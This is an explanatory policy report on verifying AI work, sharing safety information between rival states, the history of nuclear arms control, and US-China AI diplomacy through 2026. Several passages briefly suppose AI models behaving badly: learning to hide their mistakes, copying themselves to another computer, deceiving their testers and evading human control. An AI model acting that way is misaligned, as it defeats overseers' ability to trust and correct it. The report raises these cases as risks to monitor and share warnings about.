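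Newer methods are meant to check a data center's work without seeing it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a short digital fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves the site. The fingerprints do not reveal the data, but the operator must show on request that its account of the work matches them, and a false account would not match. This would protect secrets far better than a visit, but it would not find a hidden data center, and the rival would have to be sure that the recording device did nothing else.

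Hardware guarantees go further by building the check into the chip. A meter could count operations, and a lock could stop the chip if it lacked a valid license. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, so even a program that began in 2026 would not cover most chips until the early 2030s. A weaker state has most reason to fear the lock, because a leader that controlled the licenses could shut down its rival's AI industry. Requiring several governments to approve any shutdown would reduce this danger, but nobody has worked out in detail how this would work.

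Baker and colleagues are more hopeful because they would combine several methods, so a cheat who fooled one would still have to fool the others. Some of their monitoring devices could be added to existing chips, avoiding the long wait for new hardware. They found a plausible way around every obstacle they identified, but expect that states could evade the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress.

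The claim that AI verification is impossible is therefore too strong. But in 2026, the methods that work on known sites reveal a lot about the state being inspected, and methods that would reveal little are not ready. A leader that wants to reassure its rival has good reason to fund research on these less revealing methods. A leader seeking permanent supremacy has less reason to fund tools designed to limit what it learns about its rival, although it might want them to protect its own models, which are the ones most worth stealing.

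### Safety information that rivals can share

States can share information about dangers without inspectors, and the recipient can often check what it is told. If American researchers report that a training method teaches models to hide their mistakes, Chinese researchers can try the method on a small model of their own, so they don't have to trust the American government. The sender has to consider whether the information would help the recipient build stronger AI and how much it would reveal about the sender's own systems.

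Verification technology is probably the safest subject for joint work. A device that records fingerprints of network traffic does not make anyone's model more capable, and the two sides would have to examine its design together before either allowed it near a data center. Baker and colleagues likewise want mutually vetted devices and highly vetted, open-source designs for security features in chips. Joint work could also begin before any treaty exists, using test equipment that holds no secrets. The main risk is that engineers who know a device's weak points also know how to evade it.

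Shared procedures are almost as safe. Without describing their best models, governments could agree on what counts as a serious AI accident, whom to call about one, and how to record a safety test so that others can repeat it.

Warnings about particular failures are more sensitive, but the sender can leave out much of the detail. A laboratory could report that a model had copied itself to another computer, and explain how to watch for this, without revealing how it trained the model. Tests for dangerous knowledge need more care. The questions in a test of whether a model can help design a virus may themselves help someone build one, and a rival could learn from the scores what the sender's model can do. Two governments could compare how they design and run such tests while keeping the questions and scores secret.

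Methods for controlling AI may matter most, but they are the hardest to share safely. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably lowers the risk of an accident but also makes the model more useful to an army. A leading state may still share such techniques if it only wants to avoid disaster, since an accident in a Chinese laboratory could also harm Americans. It will probably withhold them if it counts every Chinese advance as a loss.

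A weaker state has reason to keep quiet because even honest disclosures can be used against it. Iraq's disclosures in 1995 were largely honest, but they made its opponents more suspicious. A Chinese laboratory that reported a dangerous accident might likewise expect Washington to use the report to argue for tighter chip controls. Governments could reduce this fear by agreeing not to use accident reports to justify penalties, but the weaker state would find that promise hard to believe from a leading state that was already looking for ways to slow it down.

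## What arms control history shows about superiority and parity

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms. The two countries first limited their long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. Countries have sometimes accepted limits while behind, though many people conclude that rivals do so only at parity. Japan agreed in 1922 to keep a smaller battle fleet than the United States, and China signed a ban on nuclear tests in 1996 after conducting 45 tests, compared with a thousand or more by the United States.

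| Case | Who led | Was lasting superiority the aim? | Verification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | The United States and Britain over Japan | Both wanted a fixed margin over Japan | Ordinary observation | Unequal limits until Japan left |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The United States, with a monopoly | Washington offered to end the monopoly, but last of all | Inspection and international ownership | No agreement |
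| SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972 | Neither overall | Each side sought particular advantages | Satellites | Limits on missiles and on defenses against them |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | The United States in technology, the Soviet Union in missiles covered | Reagan's party had promised superiority in 1980 | Inspectors on site | Both sides destroyed a whole class of missiles |
| Missile defense after 2002 | The United States | Washington said its shield was only for small hostile states | None | No limits on defenses; limits on warheads until 2026 |
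| China's nuclear forces, to 2026 | The United States and Russia | Neither offered China equal numbers | None | No limit on numbers |

### Who would disarm first

The American offer of 1946 began as a State Department report. Its drafters, who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought that inspectors alone could not stop a determined government from building bombs. They wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would have spread those plants among several countries so that no state would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

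President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan. Baruch made it tougher by adding swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as a first step.

The timetable was a harder problem than the veto. Under the text in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of existing ones only after the control system was working and penalties were in place. But one of the authority's first tasks would be to find and take control of the world's uranium, so the Soviet Union would lose its freedom to build a bomb while the United States still had bombs. If Washington then backed out, it would keep its bombs and know where the Soviet mines were. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected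 that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that Washington was asking them to give up both before it decided whether to go ahead.

Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Every country would destroy its atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect and punish violators under its own laws. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, Gromyko made no provision for inspections. The Americans would have given up their monopoly almost at once without being able to check whether the Soviet program had stopped, and Truman was unwilling to "throw away our gun" on those terms.

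In private, the American delegation was less committed to disarmament than Baruch's speech suggested. The State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946) records a discussion that August in which Admiral Turner pointed out that the United States had made no definite promise to destroy its bombs, although the public seemed to think it had. General Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, estimated that the plan's stages would take at least five years, so the United States would have kept its bombs until 1951 or later. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. By accepting the plan, Moscow would therefore have given up a bomb that was three years away, while the American stockpile remained for at least two years after that.

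Nobody at the meeting proposed a permanent monopoly. One general wanted the United States to hold a stockpile in trust for the United Nations, while a member of Baruch's team thought the problem would be easier if no country had bombs. But many American officials saw the bomb as a "winning weapon" in diplomacy and expected to stay ahead for years because they thought Soviet industry was backward. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, supported international control only after he found that the monopoly wasn't helping him negotiate with Moscow. His experience counts against the view that a dominant state can set the rules, since the United States never again had so large a nuclear lead.

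Soviet leaders could also judge American aims by what the United States was doing. *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence* (Wallace, 1946), a letter the commerce secretary sent to Truman that July, listed the bomb tests at Bikini, the continued production of bombs and the effort to secure air bases over half the globe. Wallace asked how Americans would feel if Russia had the bomb and they did not. Truman asked for his resignation in September.

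Documents from Stalin's files suggest that better terms would not have been enough to win Soviet agreement. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that Stalin launched a crash program to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser warned that Moscow's position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. The next month Stalin approved a proposal for inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. The proposal looks more like a response to bad publicity than a change of plan. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either.

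The unequal timetable therefore probably did not cause the Soviet refusal, though it made refusing easy to justify. Stalin had started building a bomb in response to the American lead, before Washington told him what it planned to do with that lead. Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had several fatal problems. They think a bargain might have been possible in a few very different circumstances, such as nuclear and conventional parity, or a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status.

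### A smaller fleet that Japan could accept

At the Washington conference of 1921–22, the United States and Britain allowed themselves 525,000 tons each of capital ships, the largest class of warship, and Japan 315,000, a ratio of ten to six. Japan had asked for ten to seven because its naval planners assumed that an attacking fleet had to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender. The American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's at ten to seven, just below that threshold, but 1.67 times as strong at ten to six.

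Japan gave way partly because its navy was already taking nearly a third of the national budget and the United States could easily outbuild it. American codebreakers had also read the cables in which Tokyo told its delegates how much they could concede. In return, the United States agreed not to build new fortifications in the Philippines or on Guam. An American fleet would therefore have to fight far from a secure harbor, which left Japan fairly safe at home despite its inferior fleet. The historian John Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, describes the limits on ships and bases as a way to favor the defender in the Pacific.

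The treaty included no inspections, so governments relied on reports from their attachés and spies. Battleships took years to build, in yards that foreigners could watch.

By the London talks of 1934, Japan no longer accepted the inequality and demanded the right to a fleet as large as anyone's. Officers who had opposed the ratio from the start had by then gained control of its naval policy. The United States and Britain refused the demand, and Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The treaty had held down the number of battleships for more than a decade, although the powers kept competing in cruisers and Japan violated its terms.

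In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a smaller battle fleet than Britain or the United States. This is the clearest case of a major power agreeing to another's superiority without first losing a war to it. That superiority was limited, because Japan could still defend its own waters and any member could leave the treaty at the end of 1936 with two years' notice. A leader in AI offering the same terms would have to leave its rival secure in some area and accept that the rival might later ask for equality.

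### Nuclear limits after the Soviet Union caught up

In January 1964 President Johnson proposed that the superpowers freeze their long-range nuclear forces. The United States then had about four land-based intercontinental missiles for every Soviet one, and Moscow rejected a freeze that would have kept it behind. In 1967 Johnson's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to give up missile defenses, but Kosygin saw nothing wrong with defending his country. The Soviet Union agreed to talks in 1968, as its missile force approached America's in size.

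The talks produced two agreements in May 1972, which Deep Cuts' *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* treats together as SALT I. One froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, had no end date and allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, later reduced to one site. Neither government had to admit inspectors, because each could count the other's silos by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with those satellites.

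Whether this was parity depended on what one counted. The freeze allowed the Soviet Union about 2,350 missile launchers and the United States about 1,700, but it left out bombers and the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States was ahead in both. Many American senators still disliked the unequal limits, and Congress asked that future treaties not limit the country to lower levels than the Soviet Union. Their reaction suggests that unequal limits can be as hard to defend in the stronger country as in the weaker one.

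The ABM Treaty did more to rule out supremacy. By giving up nationwide missile defenses, each government accepted that the other could destroy it. President Nixon was also giving up a system that Congress might soon have stopped anyway, since the Senate had come within one vote of doing so in 1969.

Maurer argues more broadly that governments often use arms control to compete. People who blame wars on the arms industry and its political allies want disarmament, those who blame weapons that reward striking first want stability, and those who blame aggressive states want an advantage over them. They can get that advantage by limiting the rival more tightly than themselves, or by agreeing to an equal limit on a technology that helps the rival more. One treaty can please all three groups, partly because they expect its benefits at different times. A disarmament campaigner may welcome a modest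 limit as a first step, while a general may welcome it because he expects it to hold the enemy back for the next five years.

If Maurer is right, two governments that both want superiority can still sign the same treaty, because each expects to gain on the other. But they can both expect this only while the outcome is in doubt. A rival that was sure the leader would stay ahead permanently would not have that reason to sign.

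The leader can also misjudge its advantage. In 1970 the United States was ahead in putting several warheads on one missile, and it tried only half-heartedly to negotiate a ban. The Soviet Union deployed its own version within about five years, on larger missiles that could carry more warheads and threaten American silos. Henry Kissinger, who had overseen the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

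### Missile defense and the INF Treaty

Ronald Reagan ran for president in 1980 on a Republican Party platform that promised military and technological superiority over the Soviet Union. In March 1983 he launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program for a missile shield that he hoped would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". That November the United States began to deploy new intermediate-range missiles in Western Europe in response to Soviet ones, and Soviet negotiators walked out of arms control talks. Four years later the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which gave inspectors more access than any earlier agreement between them.

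Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had come close to a much larger bargain at Reykjavik in October 1986, when they discussed abolishing nuclear weapons altogether. Gorbachev insisted that SDI research stay in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, but promised to share the finished missile defense. Gorbachev answered that he could not take this promise seriously when the United States would not even share dairy equipment.

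In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting on a single package and offered a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which he and Reagan signed in December. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The United States destroyed 846 of them and the Soviet Union 1,846. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited former bases at short notice and kept a permanent post outside one missile plant in each country.

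Some see the treaty as a Soviet concession under pressure. In 1981 the United States had proposed scrapping this class of missile, and Moscow had dismissed the idea. By 1987 the Soviet economy was in trouble, and Moscow faced new American missiles of this class, which could reach a target in under ten minutes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*. The Soviet Union then accepted terms close to those of 1981, destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States and admitted inspectors it had kept out for decades.

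Others point out that pressure had led to a walkout in 1983 and deadlock in 1986, and that agreement came only after Gorbachev dropped the link to missile defense. Soviet records show that Alexander Yakovlev, one of his closest advisers, argued in a February 1987 memorandum that linking the issues limited Moscow's options, and that the Politburo agreed to separate them the next day. Soviet scientists had also advised that decoys and extra missiles could defeat a shield for much less than the shield would cost.

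The treaty on long-range weapons, START I, is a better test of how much SDI mattered, because a missile shield would have threatened those weapons most. The Soviet Union kept its conditions about missile defense in those talks until 1989, and the two sides signed only in 1991. By then Congress had repeatedly cut SDI's funding, but the Soviet Union was also close to collapse. Moscow probably made most of the concessions in 1987 because it was under pressure, and it thought them safe because its fear of SDI was fading. Soviet leaders signed START I after they had come to doubt that SDI would give the United States permanent superiority, and nothing in the record suggests that they had accepted such superiority.

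### Doubt as an opening for inspectors

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) argues that doubt about a rival's intentions makes arms control more likely. The book opens in September 1987, when Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room to discuss how closely to inspect the Soviet Union and argued over whether its new leaders really meant to cooperate. A government that is sure its rival will cheat signs nothing, and one that is sure its rival will behave well may not need a treaty. Either may want one when a new leader, a cabinet reshuffle or public unrest in the other country makes it less certain. The trusting government then hedges with a lightly monitored agreement, while the suspicious one takes a risk on cooperation, but only with intrusive inspections.

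Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to a government, and cheating by its rival is worth −15 without inspectors but −2 with them. Inspections subtract 2 whether or not the rival cheats. If the government thinks the rival is 90 percent likely to cheat, an inspected treaty is worth −2.8 and it refuses. If a new leader in the rival country lowers that estimate to 60 percent, the inspected treaty is worth 0.8 and the government signs, even though it still thinks cheating is more likely than not. At 60 percent, a treaty without inspectors would be worth −5.

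In December 1986, Soviet advisers were studying how much the Iran–Contra scandal and midterm election losses had weakened Reagan, and Vaynman infers that they wondered whether his competitive policy would last. American officials also worried about what inspectors might learn. As they planned the next treaty in early 1988, Secretary of State George Shultz said they would have to balance the intrusiveness of inspections against their effect on American security.

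Vaynman has collected about 225 arms control agreements dating back to 1713. Her earlier dissertation, *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman, 2014), used data from 1816 to 2007 and found that leadership changes and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other factors. As she expected, their effect on monitoring depended on the two states' past relations.

Political change can't be enough by itself, because governments replace leaders often, and 225 agreements in three centuries is fewer than one a year worldwide. A failing economy might also cause both unrest and a wish to spend less on weapons, which would make unrest look more important than it is.

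Her argument implies that declaring supremacy as a goal does the most harm when rivals expect the goal to outlast the government that declared it. If only one president wants supremacy, a rival has some reason to risk a treaty because the next election could change the policy, but an election would change little if both parties want supremacy.

### Leaving the ABM Treaty

The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002. President Putin had called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. Less than three weeks before the withdrawal, the two presidents signed another treaty that cut each side's deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, with no inspections of its own. After the withdrawal, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never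 come into force. In 2010 the two countries signed New START, which allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year.

Russia kept accepting inspectors after the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, probably in part because the American missile defenses remained small. Fifteen years after the withdrawal, the United States had 44 interceptors to protect its territory from long-range missiles, far too few to stop the 1,550 warheads that Russia could deploy. Russia disliked the American aim but had little to fear from the existing system for the time being.

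Russia worried more about the future. Egel and Vaynman note that the United States tried hard to keep missile defense out of later negotiations and accepted only a broad reference to it in New START's preamble. In 2018 Putin presented several new weapons, including the Poseidon torpedo, as Russia's answer to the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. His explanation is plausible because the torpedo bypasses missile defenses, though leaders have good reason to blame an opponent for weapons they wanted anyway.

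China, which had only about 20 missiles able to reach the continental United States, also objected in fairly restrained terms. A shield matters much more to a country with a small arsenal. The table shows the case where a surprise attack destroys 90 percent of a country's warheads and the country can then fire the rest.

| Warheads before the attack | Survivors | Survivors that get past a shield able to stop 25 | Survivors that get past a shield able to stop 100 |
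|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 600 | 60 | 35 | 0 |
| 1,550 | 155 | 130 | 55 |

By the Pentagon's estimates, China's nuclear stockpile grew from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads in 2024. The end of the ABM Treaty was at most one of several causes. A government worried about American missile defenses would be expected to add warheads, but the fastest growth came almost two decades after the United States withdrew from the treaty, and China was expanding most of its other forces too.

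### China, New START and Golden Dome

China has never accepted a limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal and has long argued that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut first. In 2020, when the first Trump administration pressed China to join its talks with Russia, a senior Chinese arms control official, Fu Cong, said Beijing would be happy to take part if the United States came down to China's level. The United States then had nearly 4,000 warheads in its stockpile and China had perhaps 300.

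China's record only partly supports the rule that limits require parity. In 1996 China signed the treaty banning nuclear tests, which would have preserved a huge American lead in test data. But China had just finished a series of tests, so it gave up less than it might have, and neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty. American officials have since accused China of a secret test in 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*. China also objects to limits on warheads because of the transparency–security trade-off. A country with few missiles relies on hiding them, and inspectors would have to find out where they are.

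New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, expired in February 2026. RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) describes it as the last of the agreements rooted in Cold War negotiations. The treaty was already a "hollow shell" (Atlantic Council, 2026) because Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year, but President Trump said he would instead pursue a "new era of arms control" that included China.

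Adding China makes parity harder to define. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* that today's security environment and that of the New START negotiations are "night and day", partly because China's arsenal is growing so fast. Some American strategists want enough weapons to deter Russia and China together. If that meant matching their combined total, and Russia insisted on equality with the United States, China could have no weapons at all. The three countries can agree to equal ceilings only if the United States accepts that its two rivals together could have twice as many warheads as it does.

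The missile shield that Trump ordered in January 2025, later named Golden Dome, has made the problem worse. Earlier administrations said their defenses against long-range missiles were meant for small hostile states such as North Korea. Trump's order also covers attacks by major powers. Russia and China called the project deeply destabilizing in a joint statement that May. American officials describe the shield as purely defensive, as Reagan described his, but in the table a shield that could stop 100 warheads would leave a country with 600 warheads unable to retaliate. If the Chinese government thought such a shield might work, it would want to build more missiles before accepting any cap.

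Egel and Vaynman urged the United States in 2021 to stop treating missile defense as non-negotiable. They argue that many studies have found it to be of limited use despite its enormous cost. If they are right, Washington could give up a weak defense in exchange for arms limits it wants. Such a deal would be politically difficult because missile defense has strong support in both American parties, and Beijing would have to believe that a later president would not revive it.

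### Is parity a condition for limits?

Equal ceilings are easy to explain at home, and neither side has to admit that it is inferior. Daley adds that some nuclear agreements were possible partly because both sides accepted parity and mutual vulnerability, and that a race for a lasting monopoly in AI may offer no comparable basis for restraint. Agreements between rough equals have also helped to shrink arsenals. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the American stockpile has fallen from more than 30,000 warheads to 3,700 and the Russian one from more than 40,000 to 4,300, although much of the decline was surely due to the end of the Cold War.

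Egel and Vaynman argue that states can want arms limits without being at rough parity. A weaker state will sign an unequal agreement if refusing would leave it worse off. Germany accepted the one-sided Treaty of Versailles in 1919 because it could otherwise have lost its sovereignty, and Iran limited its nuclear program in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions. However, these agreements have tended not to last. Germany rearmed in the 1930s, Japan left the naval treaties, and the United States, the stronger side in the Iran deal, abandoned it in 2018.

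Whether the weaker side could still protect itself seems to explain the results better than whether the numbers were equal. Japan could still defend its home waters in 1922. In 1972 and 1987, the Soviet Union kept enough missiles to retaliate against any attack. The Baruch Plan would have left it without a bomb or its secrets while the Americans still had both. China today might doubt that a few hundred warheads could get past a large missile defense system.

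On this view, parity is one way to make a rival secure enough to accept limits, and usually the easiest to negotiate. A leader could stay well ahead and offer that security in another way, as the United States did by leaving its Pacific islands unfortified. But it could not make the rival secure while trying to remove every means the rival had of resisting it.

### Few cases and several causes

This evidence comes from about half a dozen cases, most of which could easily have turned out differently. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the whole struggle over international control of nuclear weapons in the 1940s as a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the outcome. They advise readers to learn more from how officials reasoned than from the final result.

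Each case also had several causes. In 1987 the Soviet Union had a reforming leader, a weak economy, less fear of SDI and new American missiles aimed at it, and historians cannot isolate the effect of any one of these. The evidence about motives is also uneven, because historians can read American officials' private arguments in detail but have far fewer records from Moscow and fewer still from Beijing.

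None of the leading countries in these cases announced that it would stay beyond challenge forever. Reagan's party came closest, in a campaign document, and he spent much of his second term negotiating. Nuclear weapons also differ from AI. Once a country has an assured ability to retaliate, more warheads add little, so nuclear rivals could stop at rough equality. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. They also note that private companies develop most AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades.

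Cases in which talks never began are the hardest to study. Treaties and failed negotiations leave records, but a government may never make an offer if it expects its rival to refuse, and the rival may never ask for one if it expects bad terms. Vaynman's data include pairs of countries that signed nothing, which helps show when agreements are more likely. But the data can't show whether a particular pair never held talks because one side feared the leader's aims, because of distrust that would have existed anyway, or because neither side was interested.

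## What the United States and China have said and done since 2022

Since 2022 the United States and China have agreed to talk about the dangers of AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep humans in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither has publicly agreed to let the other inspect anything or to limit what it builds. Over the same years American officials raised their stated aim from the largest possible lead to dominance, and then to an "enduring" advantage. If that aim makes rivals less willing to cooperate on safety, China should have become less willing as American officials raised it.

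The table has no column for verification because none of these steps included any.

| Step | Information sharing | Agreed limits |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022: American chip controls | None | None; Washington acted alone |
| May 2024: talks in Geneva | One exchange of views on risks | None |
| November 2024: Biden and Xi in Lima | None | Humans control any decision to use nuclear weapons |
| July 2025: American and Chinese AI plans | None | None |
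| May 2026: summit in Beijing | An official dialogue, agreed afterward | None |
| September 2026: summit in Washington | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | None |
| November 2026: meeting in Shenzhen | Nothing new announced | Humans involved in major military decisions, according to Washington |

### Chip controls and the first talks

On October 7, 2022, three weeks after Sullivan's speech about the size of the American lead, the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to sell China the most advanced AI chips and many of the tools for making them. The rules listed no steps China could take to get the restrictions lifted, so Beijing had no obvious way to earn relief by cooperating on safety.

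China joined the early discussions of AI safety despite US controls on chip exports. In November 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Two weeks later Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to hold government talks on AI, although the United States had tightened the chip controls the month before.

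American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, and each government then published its own account. The Americans said they had discussed approaches to safety and raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

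In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was narrower than the Geneva agenda but more definite. Both governments published it, though neither offered the other a way to verify compliance. It required almost no change in US policy, since the United States had adopted the same rule in 2022.

In August 2022, China broke off climate talks and several military contacts with the United States after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In July 2024, it suspended talks on nuclear arms control, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. China may have had other motives both times, but the reason it gave was Taiwan, not American technology policy.

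### Rival plans and rival groupings

The Trump administration made dominance in AI official policy in January 2025. The next month it declined to sign the closing statement of an international AI summit in Paris, which China signed.

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. Three days later, China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai. In his opening speech there, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

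The Chinese plan was probably not a reply to the American one, since the conference takes place every year and officials could hardly have written the plan in three days. Its themes were not new either. In October 2023, more than a year before Trump's order on dominance, Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative had already opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". Chinese officials were objecting to American chip policy well before American officials began to talk about dominance, which suggests they were reacting more to the policy than to the slogans.

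In December 2025, the United States started its own grouping, Pax Silica, led by the State Department. It aims to secure the supply of what AI needs, from minerals to chips and data centers. Japan, South Korea and Britain were among the first to sign its declaration, and India joined in February 2026. China is not a member, and much of the group's purpose is to reduce dependence on China.

Neither project gives the two rivals a way to cooperate on safety. Pax Silica deals with supply chains, so its members could have a secure supply of chips and still know nothing about a dangerous model in Beijing. China presents its organization mainly as a way for poorer countries to share in AI, and the organization has little chance of regulating American laboratories unless the United States joins. Both governments were preparing to shape the rules among their partners in case they never agreed on common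 ones.

### A modest purpose for the dialogue

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI. While they were preparing for it, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, proposed a limited aim for the dialogue that he calls "AI safety in parallel" (*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, 2026). He thinks that binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now, but that each country can make its own systems safer, whatever the other does, because its own security requires it.

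Talks would then let experts compare ways of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as finding new pathogens or evading human control. They would also let officials learn what the other country is doing about safety. Without that knowledge, each country's leaders will assume that the other has abandoned all caution, and will feel pressure to do the same.

Sheehan thinks American officials can tell from a long conversation whether their Chinese counterparts have seriously studied a risk, though he does not expect them to believe everything they hear. McGuire's account of Geneva, where American technical experts met Chinese diplomats, shows that this works only if both governments send people who know the subject.

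As an example of what is worth sharing, Sheehan imagines a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, and says Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. A government determined never to let anyone catch up might object to sharing it because of the 2 percent gain in capability. In practice, nobody can measure either number that precisely.

Safety in parallel suits a leader that wants supremacy because the leader doesn't have to promise anything about how it will use its power. For the same reason, it does little for a rival that fears American power more than accidents. It can help engineers in both countries avoid a shared disaster, but Chinese officials still wouldn't know what the United States would do with a decisive advantage.

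### The September agreement

The two countries first held the dialogue in September 2026, as part of trade negotiations shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry announced it along with progress on tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security at the pre-summit talks.

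After the summit, both governments announced a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) matches the American announcement on these points. The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, but the Chinese text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints beside the American one, still calls it AI.

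The announcement also left out how the channel would work. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The threshold matters because, if only threats to national security count, a laboratory that caught its model deceiving its testers might have nothing to report until the model had done damage.

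Some people compare the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The United States then had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, so a hotline does not require parity. But both sides must be willing to answer it, and in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense ministry refused a call from the US defense secretary.

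The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards on AI at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, then wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

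Trump's remark is the clearest evidence in these four years that the pursuit of supremacy held back safety cooperation. Most of the theory concerns the rival's willingness to cooperate, but here the pursuit of supremacy held back the American government. In September 2026 China was asking for more safeguards, at least in public, and the United States refused.

Xi gave up little by making his request. China is behind in chips, so curbs that slowed everyone might well have helped it, as Dodge and Hochberg would point out. As far as either government has disclosed, he also did not offer to open up a Chinese data center. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman asks for the UN to be the main channel of AI governance, just as Chinese officials had in Geneva. China's stated position had barely changed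 in two years, despite all that American officials had said about dominance during that time.

### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, on the sidelines of a regional summit in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the meeting would advance the new dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides were to share testing methods. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plans contained no commitment to slow AI development.

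It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. The talks were still due on November 17. The official Chinese account of the leaders' meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI risks, but mentions no session and no exchange of testing methods. Bessent did not describe a session either when he discussed the trip's results with CNBC. Officials may have met quietly, but they had published nothing about it by the time the leaders went home.

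What Bessent did announce was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He called it one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, quotes him describing it in several ways, and the differences are important:

- At his broadest, Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes.
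- He also said that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- At his narrowest, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

A general who ordered an attack but let an AI system choose every target would satisfy the narrowest version of the commitment and break the broadest. The Chinese account does not settle which version applies, because it says only that AI should always remain under human control and does not mention the armed forces. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the commitment will work.

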